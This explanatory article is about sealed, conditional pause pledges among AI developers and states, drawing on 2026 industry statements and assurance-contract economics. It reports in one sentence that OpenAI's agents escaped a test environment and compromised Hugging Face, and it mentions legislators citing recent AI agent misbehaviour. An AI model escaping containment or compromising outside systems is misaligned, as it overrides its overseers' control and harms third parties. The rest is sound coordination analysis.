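# Privacy-preserving conditional commitments among AI developers and states

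## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that takes effect only if a stated set or number of other parties make the same promise. Some treaties, for example, enter into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified them. In artificial intelligence, the act would be a pause in building more capable systems or a compute cap, which limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train or run a system. The parties would be frontier developers, the few companies with the most capable models, or the governments with power over them. Cryptography might let these parties pledge in secret, so that nobody learns who pledged unless enough of them did.

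The proposal is meant to break a deadlock. During 2026, several leading developers said that they would slow down, or that the industry should, provided their rivals did too, but few were prepared to go far alone.

### What developers and officials offered in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the plainest conditional offer in June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that could design their own successors. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer depended on each developer being able to confirm that the others had stopped and that nobody was using the pause to jump ahead in secret, and the systems for doing this did not exist yet. Favaro and Clark argued against simply stopping because a pause by one lab, though possible immediately,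 would mostly change which company was in front.

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the text. The signers wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the frontier, but did not promise to slow anything themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's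 staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed, so the statement is better evidence of what senior people think than of what the workforce thinks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the deadlock its usual name, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. The label fits only some cases. If a developer would honestly pause once its rivals did, it needs assurance, which a count of pledges can provide. But a count of pledges won't stop a developer that would keep training in secret after the rest had stopped, which is the true prisoner's dilemma. Favaro and Clark thought the temptation to defect quietly would be enormous, since whoever continued could inherit the lead.

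On the morning of 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the heads of three rival companies had publicly agreed with him: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their agreement was general, and the posts Berkowitz quotes give no number of firms, length of time or date. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through.

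Amodei's essay did contain one fairly exact condition. He wrote that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects would pull ahead. A short slowdown therefore requires only the other American labs to join, but a long one also requires China.

Amodei wrote on 6 December that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "we should do it" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). He thought such a pause very unlikely but worth attempting. He said it might give researchers an extra year or two for safety work (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

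It is hard to say how much willingness this shows. Only a week earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. The two positions are consistent if his main objection is that authoritarian states would get ahead, because a pause that also bound China would remove that objection. But he also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that careful developers can build it safely, and those reasons would still apply if China signed. More generally, it is easy to make a promise that depends on an event one thinks very unlikely.

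Governments offered less than the companies did. When reporters asked about Amodei's remarks, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus. Her answer, as quoted by The News International, contains no promise to pause. President Donald Trump had rejected calls for a pause because he thought restrictions would give China an advantage. Some American legislators were more sympathetic. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Gottheimer, a member of Congress, backed the employees and asked for mandatory rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of several state laws called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a warning shot. None of these responses included an offer to restrain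 a country's own developers if another country did the same.

Developers have sometimes gone first. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). It also held back general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and it began waiting 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model in research on better ones. OpenAI had paused parts of its model development in the summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). When Anthropic committed alone to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, Altman said OpenAI would follow (ABC News, *AI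 rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

These steps were sacrifices. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But the steps are small compared with a year-long pause or a lasting cap on compute, and developers keep asking others to join them in restraint on that larger scale. Whether a developer should stop without waiting for others is a separate question.

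### How a sealed pledge would work

The proposal is to move such offers out of essays and posts and into a protocol, a fixed sequence of messages between the parties' computers. In outline:

1. The parties settle openly what they would be pledging, for example to start no training run above a stated size for six months. They also settle who may take part and how the count will work.
2. Each party writes down its own condition, such as "we will pause if at least three firms pause", or else a refusal, and seals it.
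3. The protocol checks whether there is a group in which every member's condition holds.
4. If there is, the pledges of that group take effect and its members learn that they do.
5. If there is not, the seals stay shut. The parties learn that no group formed, and nothing more about who was ready to join or on what terms.

Without the seals, this is close to an assurance contract, in which nobody owes anything unless a minimum number of parties sign. Offers are sealed because an open offer can hurt the party that makes it, even if nobody accepts. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the September statements. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their talk was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules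 that protect the companies already in the lead. A developer whose sealed offer failed would face no such reaction.

A small example makes the count concrete. Take five developers, A to E, with these private conditions:

| Developer | Would pause if at least this many firms paused, itself included |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 4 |
| E | never |

If each firm waits for the others to stop first, none will. A is waiting for one other firm, B and C for two others, and D for three. The protocol can find a pause that all its participants accept by testing each group size, starting with the largest. A pause by all five fails because E refuses, but a pause by four works because A, B, C and D all accept one of that size. A pause by just A, B and C would also work, so the parties have to agree beforehand that the protocol picks the largest group that works.

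If C had sealed a refusal, every group size from two to four would fall one firm short. All five developers would learn that there was no pause, and A would not find out that B and D had been willing.

Publishing the same table would also have solved the problem, because the developers could have read each other's conditions and done the arithmetic themselves. The cryptography is therefore useful only if some developers would submit privately a condition they would not publish.

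### Two meanings of "commitment", two kinds of condition

The word "commitment" has two meanings in this subject. In law and ordinary speech, it means a promise that binds conduct. In cryptography, a commitment scheme works like a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value that nobody else can read and that the sender cannot change before opening it. Cryptographers call such a scheme "binding" because the sender cannot change the value, not because the sender must act on it. If B seals the words "we will pause if three firms do" and the condition is met, the scheme prevents B from pretending that it wrote something else, but does not make B pause. Using "pledge" for the promise and "commitment scheme" for the cryptographic method helps avoid confusion.

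There are also two kinds of condition, which are easy to confuse. The developers in the example pause *if others join*. Company safety frameworks, which set out how developers will handle dangerous models, contain promises to act *if a model proves dangerous*. If tests show that a model has a hazardous ability, the company will add safeguards, withhold the model, or stop development. People in the field call these promises if-then commitments, and a company can make one without any other company taking part.

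A protocol handles these two conditions very differently. A computer that receives the pledges can determine from them alone whether enough others have joined. The conditions refer to each other in a circle (A's answer depends on B's, which depends on A's), but a counting rule like the one above resolves this circularity. The pledges can't establish whether a model is dangerous, so somebody has to run the tests, and the others have to believe the results.

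An older proposal combined the two. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) suggested that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause certain work and notify the others, who would then pause related work. They would all resume only once adequate precautions were in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty, and Alaga and Schuett counted antitrust law among the main obstacles. They cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support for an if-then commitment but weaker support for coordination, since the statement the experts endorsed does not mention pausing because of a rival's model.

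Coordinated pausing requires developers to disclose failed tests, because the others cannot respond to a result they never hear about. Sealed pledges would be used earlier, when developers are deciding whether to join such a scheme. A single pledge could set conditions for both joining and pausing by stating that, if at least three firms sign, each will stop when any signer's model fails the agreed tests. Favaro and Clark had something similar in mind when they wrote that labs would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

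### What would have to be true

The 2026 offers were all public, made in essays, posts and a petition, and none used the kind of protocol described here. Sealed pledging has no track record in AI. The proposal rests on five premises, which bear on three separate questions: whether the parties can agree, whether anything can bind them, and whether anyone can tell if they comply.

1. **The parties want joint restraint.** The statements of 2026 are some evidence of this for the American labs, with the discount that cheap promises deserve. For governments there is much less.
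2. **Secrecy makes them readier to pledge.** Here the evidence points both ways. The heads of four rival companies endorsed slowing down under their own names. On the other hand, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the July statement's list of signers on its first day, and 267 of the 1,134 people on it were anonymous. They were employees, though, and a company's reasons for hiding may be quite different.
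3. **A protocol can count the pledges privately.** The main tool would be secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from their secret inputs and learn only that result.
4. **The result can bind.** Something outside the mathematics, such as a contract, a statute or a treaty, has to turn a successful count into an obligation. The law may also get in the way: an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, Geoff Penington, warned of antitrust problems. Altman's view in September was that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which is a weaker claim than saying that rivals may lawfully agree to stop.
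5. **Others can check compliance.** Favaro and Clark were blunt about the difficulty. Training runs, they wrote, are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and the arms-control regimes that did work took decades to build.

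## Assurance contracts and why a threshold changes the choice

A developer may refuse to pause because it fears that its rivals will carry on, which economists describe as a lack of assurance. It may instead refuse because it would rather carry on itself once its rivals have stopped, which they describe as free-riding. A threshold removes the fear much more reliably than it removes the preference for free-riding.

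The theory of assurance contracts comes from the study of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recounts Paul Samuelson's 1954 conclusion that no decentralised pricing system could supply such goods at the right level, because each person gains by pretending to want them less than they do. Assurance contracts are an attempt to show that this conclusion was too pessimistic.

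### The flooded plain

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the two motives using the example of a flooding river. A six-foot dike will hold back the water, and a lower one is useless. Each resident chooses whether to help build it. If everyone helps, each gets 900. If one resident doesn't help while the others build, that resident gets 950 and the others get 800. A resident who helps alone loses 100 and saves nothing. If nobody helps, everyone gets 0.

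The table gives one resident's own payoff under three rules.

| Rule | If the others don't help: stay home / help | If the others help: stay home / help |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 / −100 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 / 0 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 900 |

Without a contract, a resident does better by staying home whether or not the others help. If the others don't help, there is nobody to free-ride on, and the resident stays home to avoid losing 100 on a dike that the river will overflow. Tabarrok imagines a town where nobody would knowingly free-ride, but nobody knows this about their neighbours. If they all expect the others not to help, the town still floods.

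Now suppose the mayor announces that work will begin only if enough people gather at the town hall to raise the dike to six feet. This is an assurance contract, and it turns the −100 into 0. The 950 remains, so a purely selfish resident stays home and hopes that enough others turn up. Ordinary crowdfunding works the same way, since donors get their money back if a project misses its target. It has raised billions of dollars, but Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) acknowledges that it doesn't fully solve free-riding.

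The table leaves out the case where the others are exactly one person short. A resident then gets 900 by helping and 0 by staying home. Economists call such a person pivotal, and a threshold changes the choice by making it possible to be pivotal. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) showed that it is a Nash equilibrium for exactly the needed number of people to contribute, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

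If the mayor requires everyone to take part, one absence stops the work. Each resident is therefore pivotal once all the others have agreed, and nobody can free-ride.

### Why nobody may sign

Unanimity still doesn't guarantee a dike. A resident who expects anyone else to stay away gains nothing by coming, so "nobody signs" is an equilibrium too. So is almost every other pattern of failure. For a town of 25, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, only one of which produces a dike. (The count wrongly includes the 25 cases in which exactly one person holds out, who would gain 900 by joining, but removing them hardly changes the total.)

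Refunds do not remove these failures. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random remains an equilibrium when contributors to a failed project get their money back. A refund may also add equilibria, because people who contribute to a failed project lose nothing and so have no reason to change their minds. When people do choose at random, a refund raises the expected number of contributors.

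Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) were more hopeful in *Provision of Public Goods*. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. Each may offer any sum, which is returned if the total falls short. If neither offers anything, neither can gain by acting alone, because that would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.6. But it is never sensible to offer 0.6 or more. Once each person knows the other will offer less than 0.6, an offer of 0.4 or less can never complete the sum, so each should offer more than 0.4. If one person does, the other gains by paying the rest, so the equilibrium with no streetlight disappears.

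This reasoning requires each person to know what the light is worth to the other, and to trust the other not to make foolish offers. Bagnoli and Lipman call the first requirement, complete information, a very strong assumption, though small departures from it do little harm to the result in their simplest case.

An all-or-nothing pledge is easier to analyse because there is no sum to divide. If signing is no burden, signing a unanimous pledge can't hurt and might help. Even a small burden changes this. Tabarrok notes that if residents have to walk to the town hall to sign, only two equilibria are left: everyone signs or nobody does. People who expect the pledge to fail then don't sign, so it fails. For a developer, the comparable burden is the reaction of investors and rivals to an open offer.

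### Paying people when the count fails

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. A sponsor offers N people the same contract, which sets a threshold K, a payment S and a bonus F.

- If K or more people sign, each signer pays S and the sponsor produces the good. Everyone, signer or not, gets a benefit worth V.
- If fewer than K sign, the sponsor produces nothing and pays each signer F.

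Suppose that everyone must sign (K = N) and that V is greater than S. If all the others sign, signing yields V − S and refusing yields 0. If anyone else refuses, signing yields F and refusing still yields 0. Signing is therefore "dominant", meaning that it is better whatever the others do. In the dike example, a bonus of 10 would change the 0 / 0 in the bottom row of the table to 0 / 10, so a resident who is sure that the plan will fail would have a reason to sign.

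Because everyone signs, the sponsor never pays the bonus, and F can be tiny. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a promise to repay every depositor at a bank, which prevents the run that would make the promise expensive to keep.

When K is smaller than N, signing is no longer dominant. If at least K others sign, a refuser enjoys V and saves S. In equilibrium, exactly K people sign and the rest free-ride. With five people and a threshold of four, there are five such equilibria, one for each possible free-rider, and all of them produce the good. In the Foresight Institute talk *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok explains that everyone signs up for the bonus until somebody pushes the count over the threshold. But the theory doesn't determine who stays out, and if two people each expect to be the free-rider and don't sign, the contract fails.

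The good result also requires the benefit, V, to be greater than the payment, S. If it is smaller, exactly K − 1 people sign. They collect the bonus, and nobody wants to add the signature that would trigger the payment. Tabarrok sets this case aside because no sponsor would offer such a contract, but it is a real possibility when the pledge is a pause.

### When valuations are private

So far, everybody has known what the good is worth to everybody else. Tabarrok drops this assumption by drawing each person's V at random from a known range and revealing it only to that person. People then sign if their V is at least some cutoff, W. Let q be the chance that the contract succeeds if a given person signs, and p the chance that exactly K − 1 of the others sign, which makes that person pivotal. At the cutoff, signing and refusing are equally good:

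W × p = q × S − (1 − q) × F

The left side is the benefit of being pivotal. The right side is a signer's expected payment minus the expected bonus.

Suppose that V is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the good costs nothing to produce. A sponsor that wants the largest profit then sets the threshold at about half the group. The cutoff is about one half, and the contract succeeds only about half the time, a steep drop from certain success even though the good costs nothing. With five people, the threshold is three and the chance of success is exactly one half. The bonus is also no longer tiny. In a large group it has to be about as big as the payment, and the sponsor pays it half the time. A sponsor that cared more about success than profit could improve the odds by asking for less.

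Tabarrok wrote that the sponsor's expected profit in this example grows in proportion to N. The blogger jessicata (2023) found in *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* that it grows only with the square root of N, and the profit formula in Tabarrok's paper supports this correction. The formula multiplies W, K and the chance that exactly K people sign. That chance is about 8% in a group of 100 and 4% in a group of 400, so expected profit only doubles, from about 2 to about 4, while the good's total value rises from 50 to 200. With five people, expected profit is 0.47 out of a total value of 2.5. Private valuations therefore hurt the sponsor much more when the group is large than when it has only a few parties.

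The bonus doesn't raise expected profit either. In the five-person case, a sponsor expects a profit of 0.47 whether it charges 0.5 and offers a bonus of 0.5 or charges 0.27 and offers no bonus. *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence* (Lattimer and Zubrickas, 2023) analyzes this question formally. The bonus is still useful because without it there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

### Laboratory tests

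In experiments, bonuses have helped a good deal but fallen well short of the guarantee in the simple theory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students at Purdue University in groups of ten. Each student learned privately what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and the group had two minutes to pledge a total of 300. Everyone could see the running total, and nobody could withdraw a pledge. The projects were worth 600 to the group on average and never less than 469, so the group lost out whenever a project went unfunded. Across all versions of the experiment, 280 students took part.

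| What contributors got if the campaign failed | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% of the pledge | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

The difference between the two bonus schemes could easily be due to chance, but both did clearly better than refunds alone. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered, apparently because students read the slow start as a sign of free-riding. When the bonus was available for the full two minutes, many students waited until the last seconds to pledge, and some groups then fell just short. The size of the bonus also seems to matter, since an early bonus of 10% produced a success rate of only 49%.

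Cason and colleagues also calculated whether a sponsor could afford the bonuses. If the sponsor kept a margin of about 10% on successful projects, it would earn an average of 16.4 per campaign with early bonuses, 15.4 with no bonuses, and 3.1 with bonuses on all pledges.

The same three economists then studied what people infer from the offer of a bonus. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas 2024, published in *Management Science* in 2025), 168 students played entrepreneurs and investors. Each project needed the support of both its potential investors. A good project returned $3 on a $1 investment, a bad one lost the dollar, and investors could earn a safe $1.50 elsewhere. Only the entrepreneur knew for certain whether a project was good.

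When entrepreneurs decided whether to offer a $1 bonus, 45.9% of good projects were funded. When a computer assigned the bonuses at random, 17.5% were. For bad projects, the rates were 12.7% and 13.5%, respectively. Entrepreneurs offered the bonus for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones, since an entrepreneur who expects to succeed doesn't expect to pay the bonus. Much of the effect therefore came from what the offer revealed about the entrepreneur.

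The participants were students playing for about $25 each, and the bonuses were certain to be paid. The experiments are good evidence about how people coordinate, but weaker evidence about how a company would make a decision that its future might depend on.

### Letting each party name its own threshold

A dominant assurance contract sets one threshold for everybody. The sealed pledges described earlier let each developer set its own, and Reischmann (2015) tested almost exactly that rule in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. Students played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, each student could keep or contribute 10 points, and every contribution gave all five players 6 points each. A player could offer to contribute "only if at least k others do", and the computer picked the largest group whose conditions all held, which is how the pause for developers A to D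 was found.

Such offers can enlarge a group because free-riders sometimes earn more when everyone contributes. If three of the five players contribute, each contributor gets 18 points and each free-rider gets 28. If all five contribute, everyone gets 30. Each of the two free-riders can therefore safely offer to contribute only if all four others do, and once both have made that offer, everyone contributes. But if four players contribute, the one free-rider gets 34 and has no reason to join. So only groups with four or five contributors should last.

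Over the last ten rounds, players contributed 93% of the time under this rule and 60% under ordinary voluntary giving. In a second version, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project, and the others could not tell who these players were. Players who stood to gain contributed 81% and 53% of the time, respectively. In the final rounds of this version, some players tried to free-ride on successful groups, so the others' conditions no longer held and contributions collapsed. Conditions that protect a party from being exploited can therefore also allow one withdrawal to undo the whole arrangement.

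*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proves that if players avoid offers that could leave them worse off, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. All the stable outcomes in the experiment fitted this prediction. But only about half of the offers in Reischmann's data were cautious in the way the theory assumes, so the theory predicts final outcomes better than the offers that lead to them.

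*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019) describes a later version in which people can offer to contribute a chosen amount if total contributions reach a specified level. Almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when players knew each other's valuations. This version would suit a compute cap because developers could offer different degrees of restraint.

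The gains in these experiments depended largely on repetition. In the early rounds of Reischmann's experiment, the conditional rule did no better than voluntary giving. Results improved as players saw each other's past conditions and adjusted their own. Developers would have no chance to do this in a single sealed count, and in a series of failed counts they would learn only that each one had failed, without seeing each other's conditions.

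### When the pledge is a pause

A pause among AI developers differs from shared flood defence, where a neighbour who stays home doesn't make the river rise. A developer that keeps training while its rivals pause gets further ahead, and the firms that paused may end up worse off than if everyone had kept racing.

Suppose five developers each get 0 from the present race and would each get 3 if all five paused. If four pause and one doesn't, the four get −2 each and the racer gets 4. A sponsor offers each signer a bonus of 1 if too few sign. With a threshold of five, signing is the dominant strategy, as it was for the dike.

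With a threshold of four, the only equilibria (again leaving aside random choices) have exactly three signers. The sponsor pays each of them the bonus, and no company pauses. Neither of the other two companies will sign, because a fourth signature would start a pause and leave its signer with −2.

Parties can avoid this trap by choosing their own conditions. A developer that pledges to pause "only if all five pause" never faces the −2. Conditional pledges therefore seem to fit AI better than a contract with one threshold for everybody, though a condition this strict lets any one rival veto the developer's pause.

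A promise of restraint is also harder to enforce than a promise of money. Tabarrok assumes that the contract is enforceable, and a donor pays only once if the project succeeds. A developer has to maintain a pause every day and can break it at any time.

Somebody also has to fund the bonus. The sponsor of a dike collects S from each signer when the contract succeeds, and this kind of income made early bonuses affordable in the Purdue calculations, but the sponsor of a pause has no such income. The signers can't fund the bonus themselves, because they would be paying it to each other, and only a government could impose a levy on refusers. That leaves public money or a very rich benefactor. If a six-month pause cost each developer, say, $10 billion, a 20% bonus would be $2 billion each. And if everyone knew that developer E would never sign, the other four could safely sign a pledge that required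 all five and collect a total of $8 billion without pausing.

The bonus would also conflict with keeping pledges secret. Tabarrok points out that after a failed round the sponsor knows exactly who accepted the contract. Sealed pledges would hide this, so the protocol would need a way to pay signers without identifying them.

The signalling experiment suggests a more modest use for bonuses. A developer could offer to pay its rivals if a joint pause failed to form. Because the developer would be risking its own money on the claim that the pause could work, the offer would be better evidence of its intentions than an essay arguing for a pause.

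Having few players helps because each is more likely to be pivotal. In the example with private valuations, a member of a group of five has about a 38% chance of being pivotal, compared with 8% in a group of 100. But a leading developer that drops out of a pause can't be replaced, unlike a donor who drops out of a crowdfunding campaign. The closest experiment is about the holdout problem, in which a buyer needs several assets with separate owners, and an owner can block the deal by refusing to sell. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that refund bonuses helped there too.

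Those owners had something to sell and a buyer with a reason to pay for it. By contrast, a developer that expects to win the race may lose more from a joint pause than it gains. The bonus can't change that, because signers receive it only if the pause fails to form. Such a developer would sign only if it was confident that somebody else would refuse.

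## Who and how many must join

Anyone who writes a conditional pledge has to decide whose restraint to ask for in return. The condition can take four basic forms. The table applies each to five hypothetical developers, A to E, which hold 35%, 25%, 18%, 12% and 10% of the computing power at the frontier.

| Form of condition | Example | Whose refusal stops the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | "If at least four of us pause" | Any two developers |
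| Weighted share | "If developers with at least 80% of the computing power pause" | A alone, B alone, or any two of C, D and E |
| Named parties | "If A and B both pause" | A or B |
| Separate minimums | A asks for two, B and C for three, D for four | Depends on everyone's minimums |

Weighting developers by computing power makes sense if the largest are the most dangerous to leave out. With a threshold of 80%, any developer that holds more than 20% of the total has a veto. But somebody has to supply the figures, and if a developer that refuses to join understates its computing power, the signers' share will look larger than it is.

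A pledge can also combine these forms. An American lab might pledge to pause if China's leading developers and at least three American ones join, which is close to Amodei's position on a long slowdown. Some treaties similarly enter into force only when enough states have joined and those states account for a large enough share of some activity.

### Counting separate minimums

Separate minimums are the most flexible form, because the parties don't have to agree on a single threshold. Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, gives a rule for deciding who pauses. If m is the largest number such that at least m parties have a minimum of m or less, only the parties whose minimum is m or less pause. Each party counts itself, so a party with a minimum of 1 pauses in any case, and a party with a minimum of 6 in a group of five never pauses.

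In the earlier example, four developers had minimums of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the fifth would never join. The table shows how many developers would accept a pause of each size, first with these minimums, then after D becomes slightly more demanding, and then after C does too. A pause of a given size works if at least that many developers would accept it.

| Size of pause | Original minimums (2, 3, 3, 4, never) | D asks for 5 | C also asks for 4 |
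|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 accept | 4 accept | 4 accept |
| 4 | 4 accept | 3 accept | 3 accept |
| 3 | 3 accept | 3 accept | 2 accept |
| 2 | 1 accepts | 1 accepts | 1 accepts |
| **Result** | **Four pause** | **Three pause** | **Nobody pauses** |

D's change removes only D from the pause, while C's removes everybody. Crossing out names gives the same answer and makes the reason easier to see. The method is to list every developer that didn't refuse, cross out any whose condition fails, and repeat until every remaining condition holds or no names are left. In the last column, E's refusal leaves four developers. D requires five, so it drops out. That leaves three, but C requires four, so C drops out too. B requires three and only two remain, so B also drops out, leaving A, which won't pause alone.

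Crossing out also works when conditions specify weighted shares, named parties or a mixture of these. If two different groups each satisfy all their members' conditions, the two groups combined will too, because each condition only sets a minimum for who must join, and extra members can't violate it. There is therefore always a single largest group. This is no longer guaranteed if parties can object to others joining. If A will pause with B or with C but not with both, and B and C each insist on A, then either A and B or A and C could pause, and the rule doesn't determine which.

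### Why one change can undo a pause

In the example, A, B and C could pause without D, but they were the only developers who accepted a three-developer pause, so it would end if any one of them left.

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the classic example of two almost identical crowds behaving very differently. In the first crowd of 100 people, one will riot alone, another will riot once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and soon all 100 are rioting. In the second crowd, the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, so nobody follows the first. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A failed count of sealed pledges would be just as ambiguous, because five developers that narrowly missed a pause would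 look the same as five that all refused.

Granovetter's rioters join one at a time, each deciding by how many others have already joined. A computer that looks for the largest acceptable group would include everyone in the second crowd despite the gap, because each of the 100 people is willing to riot if the other 99 do. But if the person who needed one other rioter refuses outright, the computer can't hold the group together. The person who needs 99 others drops out, then the one who needs 98, and so on until only the window-breaker is left.

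Parties also have a reason to ask for more participants than they need. In Reischmann's main example, five people each have 1 unit to keep or contribute, and every contribution is worth 0.4 to each of the five. Three contributors get 1.2 each, more than the 1 they would have if nobody contributed, so everyone's true minimum is three. Suppose four people are contributing. If each has asked for only three, one can quit while the others continue, raising the quitter's payoff from 1.6 to 2.2. If each has asked for four, quitting ends the arrangement and the quitter's payoff falls to 1. A careful party therefore sets its minimum at the current size of the group, which deters free-riding but also means that any one departure ends the arrangement.

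Not everyone has to insist on full participation. If three of the five do, that is enough to keep all five contributing, even if the other two would contribute unconditionally.

In a single sealed count, the parties have no "current size" to go by. Reischmann suggests running the count five times and using the largest result, or letting the parties talk first. He argues that they would have no reason to lie in these talks, because failed coordination hurts everyone. That is plausible when the parties are building a flood dike, but less so when a developer would like its rivals to pause while it continues.

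### A racer outside or a veto inside

With the original minimums, A, B, C and D pause while E keeps training. This may not matter if E is years behind, but if E is a few months behind, the pause may mostly change who gets there first. Requiring all five to join would solve this problem, but any one of them could then prevent the pause by refusing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective, but treats only the United States and China as essential at the start. A coalition led by these two could attract other countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or else suppress their AI development enough to remove the threat. Only the United States and China could then block the agreement by refusing to join. But they are among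 the countries most likely to win an AI race, and each could demand concessions for signing.

Whether a party must join depends on how long a lead it would need to gain a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China and finds a critical window of 6.89 months. Between equally capable countries, the agreement holds only if a country that broke out would need at least that long a lead to gain a decisive advantage. The exact figure depends on the payoffs the model assumes, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but the underlying test is still useful. The agreement has to include any developer that could turn the others' pause into a decisive lead before they could respond. The list of such developers will change, because those outside the pause keep catching up while it lasts.

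Whether a named party would use its veto depends on what it expects from the race. In the two-state model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the relevant factors are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and technological uncertainty. A state that expects to lose control of whatever it builds has little reason to block a pause and might even seek one out of self-interest, while a state that expects to win and stay in control has a strong reason to refuse.

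### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

The parties can choose how many of them must join, but they don't currently know how much restraint it would take to prevent a catastrophe. A six-month pause by four developers might be more than enough, or it might be useless. Economists who study climate negotiations have tested how people behave under this kind of uncertainty.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made individual pledges, but these were not binding.

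When the students knew that 150 chips would avert the catastrophe, 18 of 20 groups averted it, but when the requirement was a random number between 100 and 200, none of 20 groups did. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had a chance of 20% or less. Average purchases fell from a little over 150 chips to fewer than 80. In half of the groups the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference.

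This collapse occurs because uncertainty about the requirement turns a problem of assurance back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a group needs exactly 150 chips and has 145. The student who buys the last five spends €5 and avoids a loss of €15. But if the requirement could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each student would like somebody else to buy it.

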